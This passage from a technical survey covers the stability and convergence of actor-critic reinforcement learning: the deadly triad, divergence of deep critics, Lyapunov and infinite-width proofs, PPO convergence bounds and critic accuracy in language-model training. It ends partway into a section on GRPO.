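A critic's estimates can grow without limit even when the critic has only one weight and every reward is zero. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised the standard example, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a version of it. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The critic represents the two values as w and 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. With a discount factor γ, the temporal-difference error at state 1 is

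0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w,

and the update adds η times this error to w, where η is the learning rate. Each update at state 1 therefore multiplies w by 1 + η(2γ − 1). For η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.098, and 100 updates multiply w by about 11,500. The update moves the estimate for state 1 toward the estimate for state 2, but because the states share a weight, the estimate for state 2 rises twice as much.

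Each update at state 2 shrinks w by a factor of 0.996, so it takes about 23 of them to undo one update at state 1. Data from the system running by itself would include enough updates at state 2, because the system leaves state 1 after one step and never returns. The weight diverges only if the training data contain state 1 far more often than the system visits it.

The example combines three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad:

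- function approximation, because one weight serves both states;
- bootstrapping, because the target contains the critic's own estimate;
- off-policy data, because the states do not appear in the proportions that the current policy would produce.

Removing any one of them stops the growth of w. With a separate weight for each state, the estimate for state 1 would settle at 0.99 times the estimate for state 2. If the target were the total reward that actually followed, which is zero, each update would shrink w by 10%. If the data came from the running system, w would decay to zero.

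*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are safe together. It contrasts TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from games played with its current policy, with a 1995 example by Leemon Baird in which sampling six states uniformly makes the weights grow without bound. The survey's rule is too general, because the usual proof that on-policy learning is stable covers only critics that are linear in their weights, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which on-policy learning also diverges.

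Baird proposed following the gradient of the whole squared error, as Werbos's Galerkin variants do. In the two-state example, each update then multiplies w by 0.904, but the method has the same bias in noisy systems.

Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, has all three ingredients, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its usual safeguard is a target network, a copy of the critic that supplies the targets and stays frozen between refreshes. If the copy in the two-state example is refreshed every 100 updates, w still diverges, but it grows 1.98-fold over those updates instead of 11,500-fold. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) reports a related trade-off in experiments with tables of values. Learning sometimes failed entirely with short intervals between refreshes, was fast but then stopped improving with medium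 intervals, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

Some convergence proofs avoid the problem by leaving out function approximation. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) bounds the number of samples an actor-critic needs when both parts learn together, but leaves function approximation to future work because of the deadly triad. Known corrections for the triad add another set of weights to the critic, so a proof that covered them would have to track three sets of changing weights at once.

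### Divergence in deep critics

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often deep critics diverge in practice. They trained simulated walking robots, mostly with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that reuses stored experience. Each critic had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalization. They chose this fragile design so that divergence would be common enough to study. A guard stopped any run in which the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average value estimate exceeded 10⁶.

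With four critic updates per simulation step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d within 80,000 steps. It stopped 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant and none of 40 on three other robots. Some runs were stopped while others with identical settings but different random seeds were not. The value estimates in the stopped runs were around 10⁵, although Walker2d runs that avoided the guard typically earned only about 250 per episode. In 30 of the 33 Walker2d runs that avoided the guard, the estimates were still climbing at the end, so those critics had not converged either.

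In the two-state example, w grows by the same factor at every update, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. Simplified theories that treat the network as linear in its weights predict the same for deep critics. But in all 72 stopped runs that Bu and colleagues fitted, the logarithm's rise slowed over time. Extending the early growth in a straight line on Walker2d predicted the stop a median of 32,000 steps too soon. Ranking runs by their early growth still correctly predicted which would fail first in about 78% of comparable pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant.

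Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread, prevented these failures but lowered the reward. Bu and colleagues ran 32 Walker2d seeds with and without it. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. On the seeds where neither version failed, the median reward was 85 with normalization and 252 without.

Normalization can also introduce errors. Batch normalization rescales activations using averages over a batch of training examples. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that, in one configuration, it made the critic's estimates much more biased. The averages came from stored data and masked the fact that the updated actor was choosing different actions.

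### Weight directions that no data can excite

The 2010 actor-critic theorem does not cover deep critics, even those that do not diverge. It requires persistence of excitation, which means the data must keep providing information about every direction in which the weights could change. In many networks, changing the weights in some directions has no effect on the output, so no data can provide information about those directions.

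Consider a hidden unit that contributes a·max(0, bx), where a and b are weights. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice in deep networks. Where bx is positive, the output is abx, and its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax). Where bx is negative, the gradient is zero. Either way the gradient is orthogonal to (a, −b), because

bx·a − ax·b = 0.

Doubling a and halving b leaves the critic's output the same at every input. The vector σ in the critic's update law is computed from that output, so it is orthogonal to (a, −b).

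The direction (a, −b) turns as the weights change, so a window of data could in principle cover every fixed direction while the weights are still moving, but not once they settle. Persistence of excitation therefore fails whenever the weights converge, even though the condition is supposed to establish convergence.

Because the unit's weights a and b move only along its gradient, a² − b² stays at its initial value if the learning steps are small enough. Suppose the correct function is max(0, x) and the ideal weights are a = b = 1. Training that starts from a = 2 and b = 1, with enough data on both sides of zero, ends at a = 1.82 and b = 0.55. Their product is 1, so the function is exactly right, but the weights are still 0.93 from the ideal ones, and more data cannot bring them closer.

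Every hidden ReLU unit adds such a direction, so a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each has at least 4,096. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have larger families of these directions. In a standard attention head, which lets one token draw on information from others, a value matrix extracts the information and an output matrix passes it on. The head's output depends on these two matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this gives 128², or 16,384, directions that no text can excite.

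Smooth activation functions such as tanh do not allow this continuous rescaling, but the ideal weights are still not unique. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit. With six tanh units in one hidden layer, these operations give 46,080 equivalent sets of weights.

The 2010 Lyapunov function measures the critic's error relative to one ideal weight vector W. The symmetry rules out a proof that the weights converge to W, but the function the critic computes can still converge, and the actor needs only that function's slope. For example, in the critic V̂ = (w₁ + w₂)x², no data can excite the difference w₁ − w₂, but w₁ + w₂ still converges to the right value as long as x keeps returning to nonzero values. A proof for such critics could measure the error in the computed function and require excitation only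 in the weight directions that change it.

For a nonlinear network, even the function is not guaranteed to converge. If b starts negative and all the data have positive x, the ReLU unit's output and gradient are both zero, so it never learns.

### Stability proofs for multilayer networks

Sokolov, Kozma, Werbos and a colleague (2013), in *Complete Stability Analysis of a Heuristic Approximate Dynamic Programming Control Design*, present a stability theorem for an actor and a critic that learn in all their layers. An earlier theorem from another group covered training of only the output weights, which in effect makes the critic linear with fixed basis functions. In the 2013 design, the critic receives both the state and the action. Each network has one hidden layer, with six tanh units in the experiments.

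Under the theorem, the weight errors of both networks are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB) if the cost and the ideal weights are bounded and the learning rates stay below certain limits. These limits depend on the inputs, hidden activations and weights throughout the run, so an engineer cannot calculate them in advance.

A more serious problem is that the proof is circular. To bound the leftover terms, Sokolov and colleagues assume upper limits on the state and on the weights of every layer, but the theorem is supposed to prove that the weight errors are bounded. Because they also assume the state is bounded, the proof doesn't show that the controller keeps the system stable.

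The critic's update rule shows why this matters. Unlike HDP, which corrects the earlier of two successive estimates, it adjusts the later estimate to agree with the earlier one. Suppose the state stays at a point where each step costs r. The correct value is r/(1 − γ). If the critic fits its target exactly at each step, then

new estimate = (old estimate − r)/γ,

and any error grows by a factor of 1/γ. With the discount factor of 0.9 from their linear experiment, that is 11% per step. Smaller learning steps slow the growth but do not stop it. The experiment would not have revealed this problem, because the state reached the target within about five steps. There the inputs to both networks are zero and the weights stop changing.

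Training both layers did help in the other experiment, balancing a pole on a cart. When the pole started 0.85 degrees from upright, both versions kept it balanced. When it started at 2 degrees, the fully trained networks stabilized the cart after about 3,000 steps, but with only the output weights trained, the cart eventually left its track.

Makumi, Patil and Dixon (2025), in *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming*, train every layer of a deeper network while the system runs. The network models the unknown dynamics f(x) rather than serving as the critic, and the designer supplies g(x). In the main test, on a system with two state variables, the network has seven hidden layers of seven units, or roughly 340 weights. The actor and critic still use three fixed basis functions, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², which can represent the optimal value function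 exactly.

The model helps with the earlier problem of data becoming uninformative as the state settles. Makumi and colleagues select 100 other states and use the model to predict how the system would move from each. The critic then reduces its Bellman error at those states as well as at the current one. This requires a sufficiently varied set of selected states instead of persistence of excitation along the trajectory, and the designer can spread those states over the whole region.

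Under these conditions, Makumi and colleagues prove that the state and the errors in the actor's and critic's weights are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB). They also assume a smooth value function, suitable learning gains and small enough initial errors. Their theorem for the deep model is likewise local, because the proof linearizes the network around its current weights, which works only while those weights are close enough to the ideal ones.

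For the model's weights to converge, the theorem requires the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights, to be persistently exciting. This is hard to maintain during control because once the state and the weights settle, the network's two outputs provide information about at most two of the roughly 340 directions in weight space. Makumi and colleagues add a leakage term, which pulls the weights toward zero and can keep the errors bounded without excitation. Without excitation, however, their gain condition requires a leakage gain above 2, because the output biases alone make the Jacobian's norm at least 1, and the simulation used a gain of only 0.001.

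In that simulation, the model's error was about half that of an earlier design that retrained the inner layers only once during the run (2.41 compared with 4.80). The state settled in about 3 seconds instead of 7.

Related proofs cover deep networks that control a system directly. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) proves a probabilistic form of UUB for a controller that follows a desired trajectory. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) trains on recorded data to avoid the excitation requirement, and *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a transformer. Following a trajectory is an easier learning problem than evaluating a policy because the controller can measure its distance from the trajectory at every moment, whereas a critic's targets depend partly on its own estimates.

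### Infinitely wide networks

For very wide networks, theorists can prove results about the function without identifying the weights. In a ReLU network that adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides by √m, gradient descent has to move the input weight of each active unit by only about 2/√m to change the network's output by 1 at the input x = 1. That is 0.2 for 100 units and 0.02 for 10,000, while the weights start at a typical size of 1. When m is large, each unit barely changes, so the network behaves like a linear critic with very many fixed, random basis functions. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

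Cohen and colleagues use this regime to analyze an actor-critic for the HJB equation of a system with noise. They prove that as both networks become infinitely wide, their outputs follow a differential equation. In this limit, the critic reduces the residual of the evaluation equation for the current policy, and the actor adjusts its actions to lower the Hamiltonian. If the Hamiltonian's gradient with respect to the action is zero only at its minimum, every equilibrium of the limiting equation consists of a correct value function and an optimal policy. Problems with the quadratic action cost assumed in the earlier ADP theorems meet this condition.

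This rules out convergence to a wrong solution but does not prove that training converges. Cohen and colleagues report that it reliably does in practice and leave the proof open. For a fixed policy, earlier work on the same critic rule proves convergence under a monotonicity condition, which roughly requires the correction to oppose the error on average over the states used for training. The two-state example violates this condition when γ > ½, because the error at state 1 is w and the correction is proportional to (2γ − 1)w, which then has the same sign as w.

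In the limit, a property of the kernel replaces persistence of excitation and ensures that any error in the function at the sampled states produces some correction. But the correction may be arbitrarily weak, because the kernel's eigenvalues approach zero. This is the infinite-dimensional version of the poor conditioning found in critics with too many basis functions.

The theorem also has conditions that a controller learning on a running machine would not meet. It assumes that the dynamics are known and that the training states come from a fixed distribution over the whole region instead of the system's own trajectory. The networks have a single hidden layer with a smooth activation function. The theorem compares them with their limit at a fixed training time, so it doesn't ensure that a network of given width stays close to the limit throughout a long run.

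Networks of ordinary size nevertheless did well in the tests. On a problem with a known exact solution, using networks with 512 hidden units, the actor's relative squared error was 0.06% in 10 dimensions and 1.6% in 200. The condition on the Hamiltonian also mattered in practice. When Cohen and colleagues constructed a problem that violates it, training settled on a suboptimal policy. This did not happen when they modified the problem to satisfy the condition.

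Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, prove a stronger result for a variant of PPO with a finite set of actions. After K iterations, the best policy found so far is within a constant times 1/√K of the optimum. In each iteration, the critic learns action values by temporal differences, using fresh data from the current policy. The actor then raises the probability of actions with high estimated values. A penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy replaces PPO's clipping.

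Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units. Liu and colleagues fix the output weights at random values of 1 or −1 and train only the input weights, which must stay within a set distance of their starting values. Fixing the output weights removes the rescaling symmetry, since doubling a unit's input weights b would require halving its output weight a.

The guarantee requires extremely wide networks. The actor's width must grow as K⁶, where K is the number of iterations, and the number of gradient steps per iteration must grow as K³. Halving the error bound takes four times as many iterations, so the actor needs about 4,096 times as many units and each iteration needs 64 times as many steps. At K = 100, K⁶ is 10¹², before any constants. The constants depend on how much the current and optimal policies differ in their distributions of states and actions, and can be very large if the current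 policy rarely takes the actions the optimal one would.

The theorem assumes that networks of this type can represent the action values of every policy. It also assumes that training starts from random weights and a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. But a language model starts reinforcement learning with pretrained weights, and its policy strongly favours a few tokens in most steps.

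### How far trained critics move from the limit

In the infinite-width limit, hidden units keep their random starting features, but those features changed in the critics that Bu and colleagues trained. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer became dormant, meaning they produced almost no output. The layer's effective rank, which measures how many independent features it provides, typically fell by more than 40% from its peak.

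These critics could still learn. With 16 updates per simulation step, the robot's rewards kept rising through 60,000 steps, and the value estimates stayed in the hundreds. It is less clear whether learning holds up over longer runs. In one run that continued to 200,000 steps, the estimates passed 1,000 and the reward ended below half its best level, although the guard never stopped the run.

Wider critics were no safer either. On Walker2d, also with 16 updates per step, the guard stopped all ten runs with 2,048 units per layer and none of the 24 runs with 256. The larger networks also trained on larger batches, 2,048 examples instead of 256, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

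## PPO with a learned critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also uses a deep critic, but when it trains a language model it can largely avoid two parts of the deadly triad, off-policy data and bootstrapping. The data come from the current policy or one a few updates older, and the critic can learn from final rewards instead of its own estimates. A convergence proof for PPO must still cover an actor and a critic that change together, as the 2010 actor-critic theorem did.

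### One step of PPO

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to repair software bugs. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote four patches for each of 64 bugs. A reward model, trained beforehand on test results, scored the patches. In general, a PPO step has four parts:

1. The model generates a batch of answers, and the program records the probability of every token it chose.
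2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. The critic estimates the value of every partial answer, and the program turns these values into an advantage for each token.
4. The program makes several small updates to the actor and the critic with the same batch, then discards it.

The critic is often as large as the policy model. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, the critic is a second network with the same architecture, except that it outputs one number instead of token probabilities.

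### Generalized advantage estimation

The advantage of a token is the difference between the expected reward after the model chooses it and the expected reward before. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the critic's temporal-difference errors,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and adds up the current and later errors with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, γ is 1, and the critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The errors are then 0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the advantages depend on λ as follows:

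| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets most of the credit because the critic's estimate rose when the model chose it, which is useful if the critic is right. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. This advantage estimate depends less on the critic but includes the randomness from sampling every later token.

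For long answers, even a λ slightly below 1 makes training depend heavily on the critic. With λ = 0.95, the final error is multiplied by only 0.00004 when it reaches a token 200 positions earlier, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. *T1* sets both γ and λ to 1.

### Clipping and batch reuse

During the updates, the program divides each token's current probability by the recorded one. The actor maximizes the average over all tokens of

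min{ ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â },

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. Li, Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, a common choice. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. If its advantage was negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.08.

Clipping only removes a token's own contribution to the gradient, so updates for other tokens can still push its ratio further outside these limits. It also applies at only one limit for each token, depending on the sign of the advantage. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, its gradient stays active however large the ratio is.

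*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ratio clipping works poorly for large vocabularies because it restricts low-probability tokens too much. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.00003 exceeds the clipping limit, though it hardly changes the model's behaviour, while a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the limit.

The first update on a fresh batch follows the ordinary policy gradient, because every ratio is 1. Later updates are biased because the ratio corrects only for the changed probability of the current token. The text before that token still came from the old policy, and the advantages still describe the old policy's behaviour. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, also note that PPO's ratio correction can introduce systematic bias. The correction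 also depends on the recorded probabilities being exact, which they may not be if separate programs handle generation and training.

### A joint bound for the actor and the critic

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that covers clipping, batch reuse and a critic that learns alongside the actor. They analyze a run of T updates in which each batch of B answers is used for K updates. Before each update, the program recalculates the advantages with the current critic. The actor then takes a step of size η, and the critic takes a step of size β toward the recorded returns.

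The theorem limits two averages over the run. One is the squared gradient of the expected reward, which is zero at a stationary point. The other is the critic's squared distance from the best weights for the current policy. If a coupling coefficient ρ is below 1, then

average squared gradient ≤ (A₀ + 4F + 4aU + 4adσ²) / (1 − ρ)

average critic error ≤ (U + d(σ² + 2A₀ + 10F)) / (1 − ρ).

The terms have the following roles:

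- A₀ contains the initial shortfall in reward divided by ηT, which decreases as training continues, and a noise term proportional to η.
- σ² bounds the variance of the sampled actor gradients.
- U contains the critic's initial error, its sampling noise, and the mismatch between the stored batch and the current policy.
- F is the actor's bias from reusing a finite batch, from learning on the old policy's text, and from clipping. It remains even if the critic is perfect.
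- a measures how strongly critic errors bias the actor.
- d measures how far the actor's steps move the critic's target, relative to how quickly the critic can follow. It is proportional to (η/β)².

The coefficient ρ is 10ad, so it is also proportional to (η/β)². It represents a feedback loop in which critic error misdirects the actor, whose movement then adds to the critic error. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) doubles the bounds at ρ = 0.5 and multiplies them by ten at ρ = 0.9. If all the other constants in ρ were 1, the actor's step would have to be less than a fortieth of the critic's. Those constants depend on the problem, and Su and colleagues warn that their theorem does not establish a universal ratio.

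The classical approach, two-time-scale analysis, makes η/β approach zero, so the critic almost settles before the policy changes noticeably. The new theorem recovers the classical result in that limit. According to Su and colleagues, a 2020 analysis by Wu and co-workers had already bounded the actor and critic errors together for a finite run, but only for a linear critic and without clipping or batch reuse.

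Both averages fall in proportion to T^(−2/5) when the step sizes are set from the planned length of the run, T, with the actor's proportional to T^(−3/5) and the critic's to T^(−2/5). The optimization term 1/(ηT), the critic's noise β and the tracking term (η/β)² then all shrink at that same rate. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates and, because the batches must also grow, about 3,200 times as many sampled answers.

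Like the UUB guarantee for the 2010 actor-critic, the bounds allow for a remaining error. However, they apply to the gradient and the critic's weights, not the controlled system's state. They also limit only averages over the run, so single updates may be much worse.

### No coupling at λ = 1

The coefficient a contains a factor that depends on λ and the length H of the answer. For γ = 1, this factor is

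1 − λ^(H−1).

The factor is zero at λ = 1, so ρ is also zero and the theorem no longer limits the ratio of the step sizes. In long answers, a small reduction in λ restores most of the coupling. For 1,000 tokens, the factor is 0.10 at λ = 0.9999 and 0.99996 at λ = 0.99.

The coupling disappears because a prediction that does not depend on the chosen token cannot change the average policy gradient. Take the earlier example of a one-token answer that is correct with probability p, and suppose there are only two tokens and the critic predicts b. The correct token contributes (1 − p)(1 − b) to the gradient and the wrong one contributes pb. Weighted by their probabilities, they add up to

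p(1 − p)(1 − b) + (1 − p)pb = p(1 − p),

which is the true gradient for every b.

The critic still affects the noise in the gradient estimate. With p = ½ and b = ½, both outcomes give an estimate of 0.25, so a single sample is enough. With b = 0, the estimates are 0.5 and 0. With b = 5, they are −2 and 2.5, and their standard deviation is nine times the true gradient. A bad critic can therefore make learning very slow even though it introduces no bias.

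This result requires answers newly sampled from the current policy and a critic that was not trained on them. At λ = 1, F still contains the terms for batch reuse and clipping.

### Testing the assumptions on a language model

The reward function must not change during training. Automatic tests or a frozen reward model can meet this condition. A penalty for moving away from the original model can violate this condition, because the penalty for the same text changes with the policy. Li, Wang and colleagues also adjust the strength of this penalty during the run, which changes the objective itself.

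**Realizable values.** For each policy visited during training, some setting of the critic's weights must give exactly the right value for all relevant partial answers. For a partly written mathematical proof, the critic would need to give the exact probability that the model will finish it correctly, accounting for the chance that the model notices an earlier mistake. No one can check whether such weights exist for a large model. Poor predictions don't rule them out, because training may have failed to find them.

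The proof assumes that, around the critic's best weights, its loss is locally convex and rises by at least a constant times the squared distance from them. Transformers conflict with this assumption because some of their weights can be rescaled without changing the output, which leaves the loss flat in some directions. Su and colleagues acknowledge that redundant parameters can violate the assumption, and they outline a different proof that would track the critic's loss instead of its weights. That proof would need additional assumptions that link the loss to value errors and limit how quickly the loss changes with the policy.

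**Controlled updates.** The KL divergence between the policy that generated the batch and the current policy must stay below a limit κ, averaged over all the text the old policy could produce, not just the batch. For 1,000-token answers and ε = 0.2, the terms in F that contain κ make the bound uninformative unless κ is below about 0.00003. For small changes, this means token probabilities typically change by less than 1%, although clipping allows 20%.

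Common implementations also differ from the algorithm in the theorem. They often rescale advantages within each batch or calculate them only once per batch. *T1* also clips the critic's updates.

### A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens

The theorem also requires every relevant token to have at least some fixed probability p_min in every state and under every policy visited. Like persistence of excitation, this condition ensures that the data cover all the possibilities. The probabilities in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10⁻⁵, and in practice it is usually far smaller. Some sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens, which makes their probability zero.

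The minimum matters because the ratio of new to old probability can be as large as 1/p_min. Suppose the model samples a token with probability 10⁻⁵ that has a negative advantage, and updates for other tokens then raise its probability to 0.5. The ratio is 50,000, and one-sided clipping leaves the gradient active. Su and colleagues therefore include the square of the largest possible ratio, R, in the term for batch reuse:

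16 R² G² A² × min{1, S/(4B)}.

G bounds the gradient of a token's log-probability, A bounds the advantage, and S is the number of possible complete trajectories. With 100,000 tokens, even a single prompt has 10¹⁰ possible two-token answers, so for any realistic batch the last factor is 1. R is at least 10⁵ unless someone can verify a smaller bound on the ratio, so the term is at least

16 × (10⁵)² × G²A² = 1.6 × 10¹¹ × G²A².

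If A also bounds the true advantages, the squared gradient cannot exceed G²A². The theorem's bound is therefore more than 10¹¹ times this limit, and it does not establish whether training converges.

A tighter bound on the ratio would not be enough, because even with R = 1 this term would be 16G²A², which the theorem multiplies by 4. The batch must also be large compared with the number of possible trajectories. For one prompt with R = 1.2, the bound from this term becomes informative only above 2.3 million samples per batch for one-token answers and 230 billion for two-token answers. Li, Wang and colleagues used 256 answers per step.

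Su and colleagues also prove a version for critics that store one value per state in a table, which replaces the number of trajectories with the number of state-action pairs. This helps greatly when many paths lead to the same states. In one of their examples, there are 2^H action sequences but only 2H − 1 critic weights. In text, however, every token sequence leads to a new state, so the states form a tree of prefixes, which Su and colleagues note can be exponentially large. After only three tokens, a table would need 10¹⁵ entries for each prompt.

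None of this proves that PPO diverges on language models. The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Su and colleagues say that nothing follows from the theorem when ρ is 1 or more, and that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO". In their small simulations, a more accurate critic did not always produce a better policy. In an eight-step problem with 64 updates per batch, a slowly learning critic was less accurate than a fast one, but its policy's final return was about 0.3% higher.

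### Two other convergence proofs

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) treats PPO's updates on each batch as one correct gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. It proves that the bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since sampling. The extra steps need no new data, so they can speed up learning when the step size is smaller than it could safely be. With an ideal step size, they can do harm. For example, gradient ascent on −x² can reach the maximum in one step, and any further biased step would move away from it.

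Döring and colleagues' main theorem covers random reshuffling of the batch. It bounds the smallest value, across passes through the batch, of the expected squared gradient at the start of a pass. The theorem does not require a minimum token probability. Their symmetric clipping removes any token whose ratio is outside the range, regardless of its advantage's sign, so no active ratio exceeds 1 + ε. The bound depends on vocabulary size only through terms that shrink with the step size.

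The theorem does not cover how the critic learns. It assumes that the advantage estimates have a bias of at most b at every state, and its bound contains a term proportional to b² that does not go away with more training. If advantages are at most 1 in size, this term is 12b² times the largest possible squared gradient. A bias of 0.1 would contribute 12% of that maximum, and a bias above 0.29 would push the term past the maximum, making the bound useless. At λ = 1, b includes critic errors that cancel in the average gradient, so the bound can be too pessimistic. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and value the theorem for the structure it reveals.

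They also examine how PPO implementations shorten GAE at the end of an episode. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that use one step of rewards, two steps and so on. Near the end, the standard formula assigns all the weight of the unavailable longer estimates to the longest available one. With λ = 0.95 and five steps left, that estimate gets 81% of the weight. Spreading the weight over all the available estimates made PPO learn substantially faster on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The change makes PPO rely more on the critic, so it may not help where the critic is poor.

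A third analysis, *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), comes close to proving that PPO finds the best policy, but under more restrictive conditions. The actor has a separate parameter for each state-action pair. The analysis uses exact gradients and advantages, so there is no sampling noise and no critic to train. The objective includes a penalty for differing from a reference policy.

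The result depends on how one measures that difference. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference policy's actions and becomes very large if the policy nearly abandons an action that the reference policy uses. With this penalty, PPO converges to the global optimum of the penalized objective, and with suitable starting parameters and step sizes, the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The reverse KL divergence, which is standard for language models, averages over the current policy's actions. With this penalty, Liu, Dai and colleagues prove only that PPO converges to a stationary point, and that it converges fast once the policy is near the optimum.

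The proof again assumes coverage, meaning that the reference policy gives every action at least some fixed probability and training starts from every state with positive probability. For a language model, the second condition would mean starting training from every possible partial answer. A model with shared weights also lacks the separate parameters that the proof uses.

### How well critics predict returns

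Many studies measure a critic by its explained variance,

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R),

where R is now the reward that the answer actually received and V the critic's prediction. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic is no better than a constant. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that R − V is exactly the advantage when λ = 1, so explained variance measures how much noise the critic removes from it. Below zero, the critic adds noise. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training compared with using the batch's average reward. To avoid starting with a harmful critic, *T1* trains it for one pass over a set of tasks before updating the policy.

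Some critics have high explained variance. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, it reached 0.79 on held-out examples for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one. But a critic can get such a score just by recognizing which prompts are easy. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on half its prompts and 5% of the time on the other half. A critic that outputs only the prompt's success rate, and never changes its prediction during an answer, explains 81% of the variance.

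Testing predictions within an answer takes more computation, because the model has to continue the answer many times from each of several points to show how often it succeeds. Li, Yan and colleagues ran this test in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained on mathematics problems. The success rate often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions stayed almost flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. During training, the critic got better at telling successful answers from unsuccessful ones, while its predictions within each answer varied less.

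They trace part of this flatness to the training target, which is the final reward at every token when γ = λ = 1. For a single answer, the critic's mean squared error equals the squared error of its average prediction plus the variance of its predictions. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2 early in an answer and 0.8 later, and the answer turns out correct. Predicting 0.2 and then 0.8 gives a mean squared error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 both times gives 0.25.

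With enough data, training would no longer favour flat predictions. Averaged over many continuations from each point, the true values have a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the flat predictions. But in training, a long partial answer rarely occurs more than once. Neighbouring partial answers differ by only one token and produce similar gradients, so training pushes their values in the same direction.

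Li, Yan and colleagues reduced both effects by training the critic at only three widely separated points per answer. This lowered the critic's error, measured against the model's observed success rates, by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. The resulting policies also performed better.

Other studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses. In *Privy to the Foil*, an ordinary PPO critic's error generally grew as the answer went on. At the last measured position, it ranked pairs of states correctly 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a critic given extra information. The ordinary critic's correlation with local changes in value was near zero, and the better critic's was only about 0.2. *TPPO* trains the critic to model how values change during an answer, which reduced the error at every measured position, though the error still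 grew toward the end. In *Le Critique*, critics with extra information explained more variance than ordinary ones in every environment. The gap was largest for Sudoku, where the extra information also improved the final reward most.

Flat predictions matter most at low λ, where the advantage depends on changes between neighbouring values, which these critics miss. PPO can still learn with a flat critic at λ = 1. In experiments by Li, Yan and colleagues, ordinary PPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42.8% to 70.2%. At λ = 1, a completely flat critic gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as in critic-free methods such as GRPO.

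## GRPO and agents that act over several turns

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains no critic, so the conditions that ADP and PPO theorems place on the critic do not apply. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save the memory and computation a critic requires, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to train a later model. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers, which is a poorer substitute for a value function when a model acts over several turns, for example by calling a tool, reading the result and calling another.

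### One credit for every token

For each prompt, the model generates G answers and a reward function scores them. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

Âᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.

GRPO assigns this number to every token in the answer, then updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. If two of eight answers are correct, each token in a correct answer gets 0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25.

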